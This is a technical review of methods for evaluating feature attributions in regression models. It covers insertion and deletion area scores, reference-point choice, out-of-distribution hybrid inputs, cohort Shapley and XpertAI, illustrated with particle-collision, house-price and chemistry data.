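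They expected the signed order to do worse, because a feature that strongly lowers a price is as useful for predicting it as one that raises it, and the signed order removes it last. Cai and colleagues similarly argue that, with classifiers, features with large negative attributions stay in the data and the new network learns from them. But on the house-price and collision data, the signed order did nearly as well as the absolute one.

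The pattern of removal is another possible cause. The original ROAR ranks features separately for each input. If floor area has its largest attribution in expensive houses, ROAR replaces it with the average in those houses first, and an exactly average floor area becomes a sign of a high price. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) avoids this in its tests on tabular data by averaging the attributions first and removing the same features from every row.

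Even a perfectly executed ROAR test would not check the ABC results, because ABC evaluates an attribution against one trained model's predictions for two particular inputs, while ROAR measures how accurately a new model can predict the true outcome across the whole data set. Suppose a table contains floor area twice, once in square metres and once in square feet, and the original model uses only the first column. A correct attribution gives all the credit to that column and scores well under ABC. When ROAR removes that column, the retrained model switches to the second and loses no accuracy, so the same attribution looks worthless.

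The opposite can happen with a feature that affects the predictions without making them more accurate, for example because the model has fitted noise. Ranking that feature highly improves an attribution's ABC score, but a model retrained without the feature may be just as accurate or more accurate.

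## The reference point and inputs unlike any data

Many of the hybrids on an insertion or deletion curve could never occur in reality, but the model's predictions for them count towards the score like any others. The reference policy largely determines how far the hybrids lie from real data.

### Physically impossible collisions

Physical laws relate the features of a CERN collision. For each electron, the momentum across the beam, p_t, follows from two of the directional momenta: p_t² = p_x² + p_y². Suppose an electron in x has p_x = 3 and p_y = 4, so p_t = 5, and its counterpart in x' has p_t = 13. Replacing only p_t in x with its value from x' gives an electron with p_x = 3, p_y = 4 and p_t = 13, which cannot exist.

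Nearly all the hybrids in this data set break a rule of this kind. The energy and the two angles also follow from the three directional momenta, and a mixture of values from two electrons satisfies all the formulas only by coincidence. A hybrid therefore describes a possible electron only if all seven features other than the charge come from the same event. When x and x' differ in every feature, 16 of the 65,536 combinations are physically possible, including x and x' themselves. An insertion run from x to x' passes through 15 hybrids, of which at most three can be possible.

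Using the average of the data as the reference point makes the problem worse, because even the end point of the curve is then an impossible input. Every real charge is +1 or −1, but the average charge is close to zero. The average also violates the formula relating p_t to p_x and p_y. For example, two electrons with p_x of 10 and −10, and p_y of 0, both have p_t = 10. Their average also has p_t = 10, although its p_x and p_y are both 0.

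The problem also occurs outside physics. In *Variable importance without impossible data*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023) give examples in which each value is ordinary but the combination is impossible, such as people who graduated from high school before they were born and patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic pressure.

### Why regression is more exposed

A classifier's predicted probability stays between 0 and 1, so one unusual input that mixes original and reference values can change the area under a 100-step deletion curve by only about 0.01. Regression outputs usually have no such limits, so one extreme prediction can make up most of the score.

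How far the predictions can stray depends on the kind of model. The CERN network uses units whose response is two straight lines, so its output can keep rising at a constant slope as an input moves away from the data. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it cannot predict a mass above the highest in the training set, though it can still be badly wrong about an impossible collision.

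### Random pairs and average references

Hama and colleagues repeated the CERN experiment with two other policies. One paired the 2,000 events at random, and the other used the average of the data as the reference for every event. The table compares Kernel SHAP's scores, in GeV, with those for the nearby pairs of the counterfactual policy:

| Reference policy | Insertion ABC | Deletion ABC' | Correlation between the two |
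|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby pairs (counterfactual) | 18.535 | 16.752 | 0.820 |
| Random pairs | 30.392 | 11.806 | −0.276 |
| Average of the data | 23.518 | 7.621 | 0.587 |

Every row uses the same network and attribution method. The insertion score is 64% higher for random pairs than for nearby pairs, but the deletion score moved in the opposite direction. The higher insertion score does not mean that Kernel SHAP explained the random pairs better.

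Part of the gap between insertion and deletion scores does not depend on the attribution. On the random pairs, random orders scored about 3.8 GeV for insertion and −3.8 GeV for deletion, which accounts for 7.6 GeV of the 18.6 GeV gap between Kernel SHAP's two scores.

The two scores would be equal in an additive model, so the correlation between them indicates how much interactions matter. A negative correlation means that the difference between the scores varies more across pairs than their sum does. Interactions therefore had a very large influence on the individual scores for the random pairs. Integrated gradients had nearly the same correlation, −0.297, so the pattern comes more from the network and the pairs than from the attribution method. For the average reference, the relation between the two scores also depended strongly on whether the event's prediction was above or below the reference's.

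Kernel SHAP ranked first under both policies, but the order of the other methods changed. LIME did well on the random pairs, with 27.008 for insertion and 10.877 for deletion, where it beat integrated gradients. With the average reference it fell to 11.892 and 1.420, about half of Kernel SHAP's insertion score and a fifth of its deletion score. Hama and colleagues note only that these comparisons are unphysical. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Kernel SHAP ran on the same kind of unphysical inputs and was not affected in the same way. Anyone using only the average reference would have concluded that LIME was a poor method for this network.

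### The pair above 150 GeV

One random pair of events had an insertion ABC of more than 150 GeV and a deletion score near zero. Hama and colleagues attributed the high score to the network's extraordinary response to artificial inputs between the two events. Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients both ranked the responsible features correctly, so both curves rose steeply.

They call the score anomalous because all the events in the data have masses between 2 and 110 GeV. But they define ABC as a sum over 17 predictions, and a sum of 150 GeV is only about 9.4 GeV per feature, which would not be remarkable. The comparison with the mass range makes sense if the published scores have already been divided by the number of features.

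The scores of random orders support this reading. On the random pairs, their standard error of 0.266 over 2,000 events implies a standard deviation of about 12 GeV, which is plausible for the average height of a curve between two unrelated events but very small for a sum of 17 masses. If the scores are averages, the insertion curve for the extreme pair ran about 150 GeV above its straight line on average, well outside the range of real masses. Kernel SHAP's average height on the nearby pairs would then be 18.535 GeV, not the 1.2 GeV that results from dividing by 16. If the house-price scores follow the same convention, its average height there would be about 6.3 million rupees, not 165,000.

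The extreme pair contributes only about 0.15 GeV to the overall average of 30.392 GeV, even if it is counted twice, once from each end. The published results do not show how many of the less extreme pairs also depend on predictions outside the range of the data.

### Outputs with a floor

Insertion scores can exceed deletion scores even when every hybrid is realistic. A mass cannot be negative, and Hama and colleagues report that the network never predicted a negative value. If the predictions for two events are 20 and 30 GeV, the straight line averages 25 GeV, so the deletion curve can lie at most 25 GeV below it on average, while the insertion curve has no such limit above it. The predictions are also positively skewed, with many low values and a long tail of high ones, which leaves more room above a typical line than below it. Hama and colleagues say this is why insertion scores were much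 higher than deletion scores under the two new policies.

The size of the gap must depend on the distance between the points as well as on the floor. The nearby pairs used the same network with the same floor, and their two scores differed by only 1.8 GeV. Distance matters either because bigger swings reach the floor more often or because the hybrids are further from the data.

A tester can distinguish the two causes by checking the predictions along each curve. Predictions within the range of the training outcomes are compatible with ordinary skew, while a prediction of 200 GeV is clear evidence of extrapolation. Scoring the logarithm of the mass would remove the floor and reduce the skew, but would not make the inputs more realistic.

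### Whether these predictions mean anything

Mase and colleagues say that predictions far from the training data are unreliable at best and possibly meaningless, and that users cannot trust an explanation based on them. Two of these researchers, Mase and Owen, also co-wrote the ABC paper, so at least two of the method's three designers share this concern.

The best evidence from regression comes from *Please Stop Permuting Features* by Hooker and Mentch (2019; this is Giles Hooker, not the Hooker who proposed ROAR). They studied a method that measures a feature's importance by shuffling its values among the data points and recording how much the model's accuracy drops. Like ABC, this method relies on hybrids. They simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, so they knew how important each feature was. The first five had equal weights. When all the features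 were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models ranked them correctly.

They then gave the first two features a correlation of 0.9. The linear models still ranked the features correctly, but the forests and neural networks now ranked those two above the three other features that also had a weight of 1, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Shuffling one of the correlated features creates combinations of high and low values that rarely occur in the data, and the flexible models had learned nothing reliable about them. With 5,000 observations instead of 100, the error disappeared for weak correlations but not for strong ones.

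Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, make a similar case against the image tests. They used a two-dimensional map to compare a bird classifier's internal representations of 100 partly masked images with those of 500 unaltered ones. Once 40% of an image was blacked out, its representation was far from those of the unaltered images. Blurred images stayed somewhat closer. This result comes only from a classifier, and the map gives a rough idea of distance at best. Gomez and colleagues suggest that the problem arises partly because the tests remove the object the classifier expects to find. A hybrid of two houses avoids that problem, since it still has a floor area and a number of bedrooms.

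The reply to the critics is that the model's behaviour on a hybrid is a fact about the model. Mase and colleagues themselves point out that anyone can run a model to see how changing a feature affects its output. For the 150 GeV pair, the network does respond wildly to certain combinations of features, and both attribution methods found which ones. Knowing these combinations could be useful to an engineer, for instance if a faulty detector might produce them.

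The same reply applies to the simulation. Hooker and Mentch judged the importance scores against the process that generated the data. The forest had learned to respond to the correlated features in the empty regions, so the scores were a fair description of the forest but a poor one of the process.

The reply therefore works if ABC tests whether an attribution describes the model between two chosen points, but it is less convincing if the score is meant to show that the attribution explains a decision about a real case. A network could handle every real collision correctly and still behave erratically on impossible ones, and that erratic behaviour would strongly affect the score.

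Relying on hybrids also makes deception possible. Slack and colleagues, cited by Mase and colleagues, showed that an algorithm can make unfair predictions about real people yet look fair under LIME and SHAP, because it behaves differently on artificial inputs. ABC uses artificial inputs too, so a high score would not rule out this kind of manipulation.

### Closer reference points

The simplest remedy is to choose x' close to x, as in the counterfactual policy. Hybrids of two nearby collisions still violate the formulas, but only slightly. If p_t changes from 5 to 5.1 while p_x and p_y stay at 3 and 4, the resulting electron closely resembles a real one. The correlation of 0.820 between insertion and deletion scores suggests that the network behaves much more regularly on such inputs.

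A closer reference also changes the question. Comparing a house with its neighbour shows why their prices differ, but not why both are expensive. Hama and colleagues discuss an extreme case in image classification, where the reference is the photograph with only a few pixels changed so that the classifier gives a different answer. A deletion test with that reference shows that a few pixels determine the classification, while an insertion test starting from a blurred image may show that it depends on many. They consider both results correct because the tests address different questions.

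With images, removing information also conflicts with staying realistic. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the replacements that remove information best also push images away from the training data fastest. Insertion tests start from an unrealistic image and favour whichever attribution gets the classifier away from it in the fewest steps. These results are for classifiers; in regression, if x and x' are both real observations, the curve starts and ends in the data and leaves it only in between.

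### Realistic replacement values

Another remedy is to replace the removed features with values that fit the remaining ones. Mase and colleagues describe two such methods for Shapley values. Frye and colleagues train a neural network to learn which combinations of features are realistic. Aas and colleagues give more weight to data points that resemble x in the remaining features. Mase and colleagues object that both methods still use combinations that nobody has observed. The neural network method also depends on how well the network has learned the data, and the weighting method needs a setting for every subset of features.

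Realistic replacement also makes the score a measure of how much information the remaining features carry, so the score can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. In the CERN data, a tester could remove an electron's energy, its momentum across the beam and both its angles, and the three directional momenta would still determine all four. The only realistic replacements would be the original values, so the first four steps of the curve would be flat even if the network relied heavily on the energy. When all the features have been removed, the curve ends at the average prediction over the data instead of at f(x'), so the straight line changes too.

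Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, apply the same idea to importance measures based on shuffling. They restrict the shuffling to account for the dependence between features, and report that this reduces or eliminates extrapolation. Hooker and Mentch likewise recommend conditional shuffling, or training a new model without the feature.

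Other researchers have changed the attribution methods instead of the test. The straight path of integrated gradients can pass through unrealistic inputs, so several groups have used image generators to create a curved path through more realistic ones. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, tested whether the curve itself helps. They straightened the path between the same end points and compared the attributions on three image collections, using two classifiers and nine measures.

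For paths from a diffusion model, the straight line did better in 33 of 48 comparisons and the curve in three. For a second type of generator, the straight line did better in ten, the curve did better in 13, and 25 showed no clear difference. The choice of reference mattered more. Averaging integrated gradients over 16 random-noise images gave a deletion AUC of 0.090 and an insertion AUC of 0.458, compared with 0.264 and 0.277 for the usual black image.

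These results again come only from classifiers. The study's deletion and insertion tests also replaced pixels with an average colour, so they scored the attributions on unrealistic images. Such a test might give too low a score to an attribution that describes the classifier's behaviour on realistic images. One part of the argument does apply to regression. In an additive model, every path between the same two points gives the same attributions, so the path can matter only when features interact.

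For tabular data, *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) replaces the straight line with a gradual shift between feature values that occur in the data. A binary feature then never takes a value such as 0.4, but the combination of feature values may still be unrealistic. The results were mixed, and Kernel SHAP and simple feature removal remained highly competitive. According to the paper, this is because those methods define importance by replacing features, which is also how the tests work.

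### Training on masked inputs

Gomez and colleagues note that the masked images in the tests differ from the crops, flips and colour changes usually used to train classifiers. A developer could therefore add masked inputs to the training data. If the training minimizes squared error, the model learns to predict the average outcome given the visible features. This has much the same effect as averaging over realistic replacements, but doesn't require a separate model to generate them.

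Masked training does not transfer easily to ABC. A hybrid of two collisions has no correct mass to use as a training target, whereas a masked collision can keep the mass of the original event. The developer would have to mark features as missing instead of copying them from x', which would make ABC a different test. Masked training also produces a new model, so it cannot be used to check an attribution for a model that is already in use.

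### Orders that leave the data at different speeds

Unrealistic inputs are a bigger problem because they affect some attributions more than others, as Wang and Wang (2022) found in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*. When they removed pixels from ImageNet photographs, removing them in random order initially lowered the classifier's score faster than removing them in the order given by Grad-CAM. This seems to be because random removal scatters isolated dots across the image, which disturb the classifier more than the connected patches removed in Grad-CAM's order.

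To separate the two effects, they took the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest and removed them in random order. This lowered the score faster than either original order, so both the location of the pixels and the scattered pattern contributed. An attribution can therefore get a better score by producing a more disruptive pattern. The experiment used only classifiers, but the order of changes could matter in regression too, since one order may create a badly inconsistent collision at the first step and another only near the end.

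*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) addresses a related bias in tests of language models. These tests keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution. Two methods can rank the words identically, but if their average attributions are 0.8 and 0.2, the test keeps four times as many words for the first, which may score better for that reason alone. Huang and Chan raise each method's attributions to a power chosen so that the test keeps the same expected share of words for every method. They then repeat the test for different shares.

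ABC does not need this correction, because it changes exactly one feature per step for every attribution. But the number of changed features only roughly indicates how unrealistic an input has become. No comparable correction makes the inputs produced by two feature orders equally far from the data at each step.

### High scores from a different computation

A hybrid can also produce a plausible prediction for the wrong reasons. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) searched for the pixel rankings with the highest insertion scores on image classifiers. On ImageNet, their rankings scored 0.729 for VGG16 and 0.849 for ResNet50, compared with 0.487 and 0.566 for the best existing method in their comparison.

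They then tested whether these scores depended on the same internal features as the original predictions. For each photograph, they switched off channels in a late layer of the network, each time choosing the one whose removal weakened the prediction most, until the probability of the predicted class had fallen by half. They reran the insertion test with those channels off. The optimized rankings kept 79.3% of their score on VGG16 and 82.2% on ResNet50, while the other methods in the main comparison kept between 36% and 46%. Switching off the same number of random channels had almost no effect on any method.

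The optimized rankings therefore made the network produce the right class in another way. Zhang and McMillan also applied the same optimization to a completely black image, which contained nothing to recognize. VGG16 still predicted the requested class in about 95% of cases and ResNet50 in 97%.

Restricting the search to keep the network's internal activity closer to its activity on the original photograph lowered the insertion scores, but they remained competitive. The share of the score that remained after the channels were removed fell to the level of the other methods.

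The evidence has several limits. Switching off channels can put a network into an unnatural state, and a similar check on a transformer did not clearly separate the optimized rankings from those of some ordinary methods. The experiments replaced removed pixels with black, blurred or plain-coloured ones, and Zhang and McMillan think more realistic replacements might reduce the effect. They tested only image classifiers, but the same problem could arise in regression. Even if every prediction on an insertion curve lies between 2 and 110 GeV, which rules out the most obvious extrapolation, the network may compute those values differently from the way it does for real collisions.

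## Scores computed only from observed data

An area score can avoid hybrid inputs by averaging over real data points. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, by the three researchers who designed ABC, takes this approach with a conditional ABC. This score keeps the two curves and the straight line of the ordinary ABC, but replaces each prediction on a hybrid with the average prediction for observations that resemble the target point.

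### Cohorts and cohort means

The tester first decides, one feature at a time, which observations count as similar to the target. For a feature with only a few values, such as whether a house has a lift, "similar" can mean "equal". A continuous feature needs a tolerance. In the CERN experiment, two values were similar if they differed by at most 10% of the feature's range in the data. If a momentum ranges from −100 to 100 GeV and the target's value is 30 GeV, every event with a momentum between 10 and 50 GeV is similar to the target for this feature.

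The cohort for a set of features u, written C(u), contains every observation that is similar to the target on all the features in u, whatever its other values. The cohort mean is

ν(u) = 1/|C(u)| × Σ f(xᵢ), over all observations i in C(u)

When u contains no features, the cohort is the whole data set. Adding a feature can only remove observations, and the target observation always stays, so the cohort always has at least one observation to average.

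To draw the insertion curve, the tester sorts the features from the highest attribution to the lowest and adds them to u one by one, recording the cohort mean each time. The curve starts at the average prediction for all the data and ends at the average for observations similar to the target on every feature, often only the target itself. The deletion curve adds the features in the opposite order. The tester computes ABC and ABC' from the two curves as before, but no longer has to choose a reference point.

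A data set with four rows and two binary features shows the calculation. The target is the first row.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average of all four predictions is 5. Two rows match the target on feature 1, and their average prediction is 8. Only the target matches on both features, and its prediction is 10, so the curve is 5, 8, 10. The curve's values add up to 23 and the straight line's to 22.5, so ABC is 0.5. Starting with feature 2 gives the curve 5, 7, 10 and an ABC of −0.5.

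The ordinary ABC, with (0, 0) as the reference, would be 1 for the better order. The conditional score is half as large because it compares the target with the average row, and on each feature half the rows share the target's value.

*Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2019) had already introduced cohort Shapley, an attribution method that applies the Shapley formula to cohort means instead of to predictions on hybrids. In the example, matching on feature 1 raises the mean by 3 whether or not the rows already match on feature 2, and matching on feature 2 raises it by 2. The cohort Shapley values are therefore 3 and 2, which add up to the difference between 10 and 5.

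An exact calculation requires a cohort mean for every set of features. A faster version, integrated gradient cohort Shapley (IGCS), gradually reduces the weight of dissimilar observations instead of removing them all at once, and adds up the gradient of the weighted mean along the way. It also gives 3 and 2 in the four-row example. Only the weights vary, so a binary feature never takes a value such as 0.4.

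### Opposite rankings on the CERN data

Hama and colleagues computed the conditional ABC for 2,000 held-out collisions, using the same network as before. They also scored the cohort methods on the ordinary ABC, using the nearby pairs from the earlier experiment. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Method | Conditional, insertion | Conditional, deletion | Ordinary, insertion | Ordinary, deletion |
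|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort Shapley | 10.213 | 9.176 | 5.807 | 5.884 |
| IGCS | 9.726 | 8.835 | 6.077 | 6.176 |
| Kernel weights | 6.569 | 5.866 | 8.759 | 9.259 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.260 | 2.192 | 18.289 | 16.315 |
| Kernel SHAP | – | – | 18.535 | 16.752 |
| Uniqueness Shapley | 1.243 | 3.117 | – | – |
| Random order | −0.461 | 0.406 | – | – |

The kernel method replaces the yes-or-no similarity rule with weights that fall as an observation gets further from the target. Uniqueness Shapley ranks features by how much each one narrows the cohort, without using the predictions.

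The two scores rank the methods very differently. Cohort Shapley comes first on the conditional score and last of the five methods tested on the ordinary one, while integrated gradients nearly ties for last on the conditional score and is a close second on the ordinary one. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* acknowledges that the conditional score may be unfair to integrated gradients, which is designed to find features that change the model's output, not the cohort mean. The ordinary score is similarly unfair to cohort Shapley, because cohort Shapley's attributions explain how a collision differs from the average, but the test measures how it differs from one particular neighbour.

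Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) argue in *Null importance* that researchers should benchmark methods against each other only if the methods share a definition of an irrelevant feature. By that standard, the comparison between cohort Shapley and IGCS is sound, but the one between cohort Shapley and integrated gradients cannot show which method is better.

Integrated gradients was at a further disadvantage on the conditional score. The researchers calculated its attributions separately for about two million pairs of collisions, so each attribution explained the difference from one other collision, but every curve started at the average of all collisions. Averaging each collision's attributions over all its reference collisions before ranking the features would have been fairer.

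Uniqueness Shapley beat integrated gradients on deletion without using any predictions, and their totals are nearly equal, at 4.36 and 4.45. A feature on which the target is an outlier often moves the cohort mean substantially, so an attribution can get a moderate conditional score from the shape of the data alone. For this data set, a score of 2 or 3 is therefore weak evidence that an attribution reflects the model, even though random orders score close to zero.

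### Scoring the model's errors

The conditional ABC needs only one number per observation, so it can score residuals (the true outcome minus the prediction) instead of predictions. The ordinary ABC cannot score residuals, because a hybrid has no true outcome. If a feature matters for the residuals, that suggests the model could have used it better.

On the CERN residuals, cohort Shapley scored 1.239 for insertion and 1.034 for deletion, and IGCS scored 1.155 and 0.993. The kernel method scored about half as much, and uniqueness Shapley scored only 0.108 and 0.254. Random orders scored within about one standard error of zero. All the scores are much lower than those for predictions because the network's residuals are small.

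These scores do not show that the errors follow a real pattern. Cohort Shapley's order comes from the same cohort means that are used to score it, so it can score well by fitting noise. With two features, its total of ABC and ABC' is the absolute difference between the two single-feature cohort means, which is never negative, even for random residuals. A random order is not a sufficient control for this, and a better one would be to shuffle the residuals among the observations, recompute the attributions and score them again.

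### A chemistry problem with 1,024 features

The second experiment concerned logP, which measures how readily a molecule dissolves in fats as opposed to water. It used 1,024 binary features, far too many to compute exact cohort Shapley values. Each feature records whether a molecule contains certain small structures. There were originally 45,033 structures, so each feature stands for about 44 of them. Two molecules were similar on a feature if they had the same value.

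The researchers compared IGCS with estimates of cohort Shapley from random sampling, on 2,000 held-out molecules:

| Method | Insertion ABC | Deletion ABC' | Seconds per molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 2,049 samples | 0.052 | 0.063 | 0.517 |
| Sampling, 100,000 samples | 0.071 | 0.060 | 14.760 |
| Sampling, 500,000 samples | 0.149 | 0.179 | 74.503 |
| IGCS, 50 steps | 0.318 | 0.637 | 0.516 |
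| IGCS, 200 steps | 0.330 | 0.664 | 0.661 |

In about half a second per molecule, IGCS scored six times as high as sampling on insertion and ten times as high on deletion. Sampling still scored lower with half a million samples. The sampled values are correct on average, but their noise scrambles the order of features with similar values, which usually reduces the area.

The experiment also allows a rough check against chemistry, because the logP values in the data were calculated by adding fixed contributions from fragments of each molecule. In one randomly chosen molecule, IGCS gave a nitrogen feature −0.017 and a carbon–hydrogen group +0.030. The corresponding fragment contributions are −0.319, which counts twice in this molecule, and +0.158. The signs agree, but nitrogen has the larger effect on logP and the smaller attribution. The researchers do not treat the fragment values as ground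 truth, because the 1,024 features do not correspond exactly to fragments.

The published scores are almost certainly averages per feature rather than total areas, a question the CERN results left open. If they were total areas, a score of 0.330 over 1,024 steps would put the average curve only 0.0003 above its straight line, which is implausibly small when this one molecule's logP is 1.66 above the average. Averages per feature also fit the collision pair that scored above 150 GeV.

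### Cohorts that shrink to one observation

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes a case where feature values count as similar only if they are equal, and the target shares no feature value with any other observation. The first feature considered then reduces the cohort to the target alone, so it gets all the credit. Averaging over every order therefore gives all the features the same attribution, regardless of the model.

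The conditional ABC fails in the same situation. If m is the average prediction for all the data, every curve jumps from m to f(x) after one step and stays there, so every order has the same score:

ABC = (n − 1)/2 × (f(x) − m)

The score is then positive for any target with an above-average prediction and negative for any with a below-average prediction, regardless of the attribution. A very wide tolerance is no better, because if every observation is similar to the target, the cohort mean never changes and every score is zero.

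A useful tolerance lies somewhere in between, and there is no rule for choosing it. Sundararajan and Najmi tried tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations on data from 442 diabetes patients. They found that the attributions changed with the tolerance, and saw no clear way to choose one. Mase and colleagues cite studies of similar grouping problems in which using more than about five or ten groups per variable brought little further benefit. They accept that choosing the rule is a burden, but prefer a rule that people can read and debate to a second black-box model that fills in missing values. All the CERN cohort scores use the 10% tolerance, so it is unknown how much another choice would change them. A tolerance based on the range also depends on outliers, since a single extreme event widens it for every other event.

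Even with a sensible tolerance, the last few cohorts on a curve may contain only a handful of observations. Mase and colleagues concede that averages over so few observations can be poorly determined, but consider them much better determined than predictions for extreme or impossible inputs. The averages also depend on the sample, so adding a thousand houses to the data can change the score even if the model, target and attribution stay the same. Two conditional ABC scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same observations and the same similarity rule.

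Rare features make cohorts shrink at very different speeds. About a quarter of the chemistry features are present in 26 or fewer of the 2,000 molecules. Matching the target on the presence of one of these features removes nearly all the other molecules from the cohort, while matching on its absence removes hardly any. This may be why deletion scores were twice as high as insertion scores. In both molecules that the researchers examined closely, the feature that lowered logP most was one the molecule lacked. A deletion run that starts with absent features keeps a large cohort, and a low average, for longer.

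### Credit for features the model never uses

When features are correlated, a cohort mean can move even if the model ignores the feature in question. Suppose a model predicts a price of 200 for a large home and 100 for a small one, in thousands of dollars, and never looks at whether the building has a lift. In the data, large homes usually have one:

| Floor area | Lift | Number of homes | Predicted price |
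|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Yes | 4 | 200 |
| Large | No | 1 | 200 |
| Small | Yes | 1 | 100 |
| Small | No | 4 | 100 |

In one example, the target is a large home with a lift. The average prediction is 150 for all homes and 180 for the five homes with a lift, because four of them are large. It is 200 for the large homes, and also 200 for the large homes with a lift. Matching on floor area therefore raises the average by 50 if done first and by 20 if done after matching on the lift, so Cohort Shapley gives floor area the mean of the two, 35. Matching on the lift raises the average by 30 if done first and by 0 if done second, so the lift gets 15, or 30% of the credit, even though it did not affect the price.

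The correlation also gives even the wrong order a positive score. With the floor area first, the curve is 150, 200, 200 and ABC is 25. With the lift first, the curve is 150, 180, 200 and ABC is 5. A random order therefore averages 15 for insertion, and it averages −15 for deletion. Under the ordinary ABC, both averages would be zero because the model is additive. The conditional score doesn't guarantee this because the two features carry overlapping information, which makes the cohort means interact even though the model's inputs do not. Even for a linear model, the score therefore needs to be compared with the scores of random orders.

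Even a very slight correlation can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Mase and colleagues give an example with three binary features and a model that uses only the first two. If all eight combinations are equally common, the third feature gets no credit. If one combination never occurs, the third feature gets a credit of 2/63 for one of the targets.

Sundararajan and Najmi consider such credit a defect. Their linear model of the diabetes data used only three of the ten features, but the other seven also received attributions. They warn that in a fairness audit, this could lead people to believe that a model uses a feature when it does not. The credit can also mislead someone who wants a different decision. Mase and colleagues say it would be bad advice to tell a loan applicant to change something that the lender's model does not use.

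Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested the loan case. They ranked each applicant's features by two kinds of Shapley value, one that breaks the correlations between features and one that respects them, as cohort Shapley does. They then set the top features to their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much more when they used the ranking from the first kind. The procedure is in effect an ordinary deletion test with an average reference, so this result is expected.

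In their second test, Chen and colleagues wanted to learn which genes affected a drug response, rather than which genes the model used. They simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, using real measurements of gene activity, and trained a sparse linear model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The ranking that accounted for correlations found more of the 40 genes, because it also gave credit to genes the model had not selected. They conclude that the right choice of ranking depends on the application.

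The main argument for crediting features that a model doesn't use comes from work on fairness. A lender can leave race out of a model and still discriminate through postcodes, a practice known as redlining. Any method that only changes the model's inputs will give race zero importance. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that values based on conditional averages can help diagnose such proxies for race.

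Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, applied the idea to COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. They had only its predictions for 5,278 Black and White defendants in Florida, and race was not one of its inputs. They coded a prediction of reoffending as 1 and any other prediction as 0, and found that, on average, race raised the prediction by 0.067 for Black defendants and lowered it by 0.101 for White defendants.

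Those numbers show that the predictions are associated with race, but not how the association arises. Mase and colleagues cite a separate analysis that found no evidence that COMPAS scores depend on race except through age and criminal history. Cohort Shapley can also understate a proxy problem, because closely related features share credit. If the data include both race and a near-copy of it, each may look only half as important as it would alone.

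*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) distinguishes between whether a feature can stand in for a protected characteristic and whether the model actually uses the feature. A score computed from observed data can reveal the former. Showing that a complex model uses the feature requires changing the feature's value and checking whether the prediction changes, which outside researchers cannot do with a proprietary system such as COMPAS.

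## Choosing a reference output and comparing scores, 2024 to 2026

Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues pointed out in *Toward Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Regression Models* (2022) that "Why is the output above 0?" and "Why is it above 50?" are different questions about the same prediction. A classifier's output can be measured from the decision boundary between its classes, but a regression model has no such natural level, so whoever asks for the explanation has to choose a reference output. That choice affects both the attribution and the area score.

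### Explaining one range of outputs

XpertAI, a method from 2024 that its designers have since revised, builds the reference output into the attribution. Letzgus and colleagues split a prediction y into bands of width τ:

z_m = min(max(y − mτ, 0), τ), for m = 0, 1, 2, …

Each band is called a range expert. With bands of width 25, a prediction y of 60 splits into 25, 25 and 10. The bands add up to y if y is positive, and adding a constant to every prediction can make them all positive. To ask why the prediction is above 50, a user gives the bands above 50 a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0. An ordinary attribution method then explains this weighted sum instead of y.

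For integrated gradients, this means splitting the path according to which band the prediction is in. A band's gradient equals the model's gradient while the prediction is inside the band and is zero elsewhere. Suppose a model's score for a wine rises from 0 to 50 over the first half of the path, entirely because of price, and from 50 to 60 over the second half, entirely because of acidity. Ordinary integrated gradients assigns 50 to price and 10 to acidity. When the question is why the score is above 50, price gets 0 and acidity still gets 10.

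Letzgus and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model trained on several thousand Spanish red wines. Price was by far the most important feature in the ordinary attributions for excellent wines. It mattered much less when these wines were compared with average ones, and hardly at all when they were compared with good ones.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs an extra step, because all the bands depend on the same output neuron and would get the same attributions apart from their scale. Letzgus and colleagues therefore train a new top layer with a separate output for each band. This layer might produce the right outputs from different features than the original model used, so they randomly switch off some of its inputs during training to make this less likely.

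For people whom a face model judged to be over 77, XpertAI indicated that the mouth area lowered the predicted age relative to 77, which the ordinary LRP attributions did not show. To check this surprising result, the researchers replaced the mouth with one from an average, younger face, which did raise the predicted age in many cases.

### ABC with a chosen reference output

Letzgus and colleagues adapted ABC to score these attributions. They draw the reference points from observations whose output is near the chosen reference output, add ABC and ABC', and average over several draws. To test an answer to "why above 50?", they therefore replace features with those of real cases whose output is near 50.

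Their claim that the straight line represents random sorting does not hold for either area alone when features interact. This does not affect XpertAI's scores, because they add the two areas and the line cancels in the sum.

They also divide each score by "the distance between the sample and the baseline", without saying whether they mean a distance between inputs or between outputs. Dividing by a difference in output cancels the units of the prediction, while dividing by a distance between inputs gives a rate of change that depends on how the features are scaled. The published scores suggest that they divide by a difference in output. On a data set of handwritten digits with targets between 0 and 1, the scores go up to 1.36, although two curves on that scale would rarely be more than 1 apart on average. Dividing by an output difference below 1 would explain the higher values.

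The table shows how much the score increases when XpertAI replaces the plain version of each method. Each model had three bands, and the test cases came from the top band.

| Data set | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | +50.7% | +7.2% |
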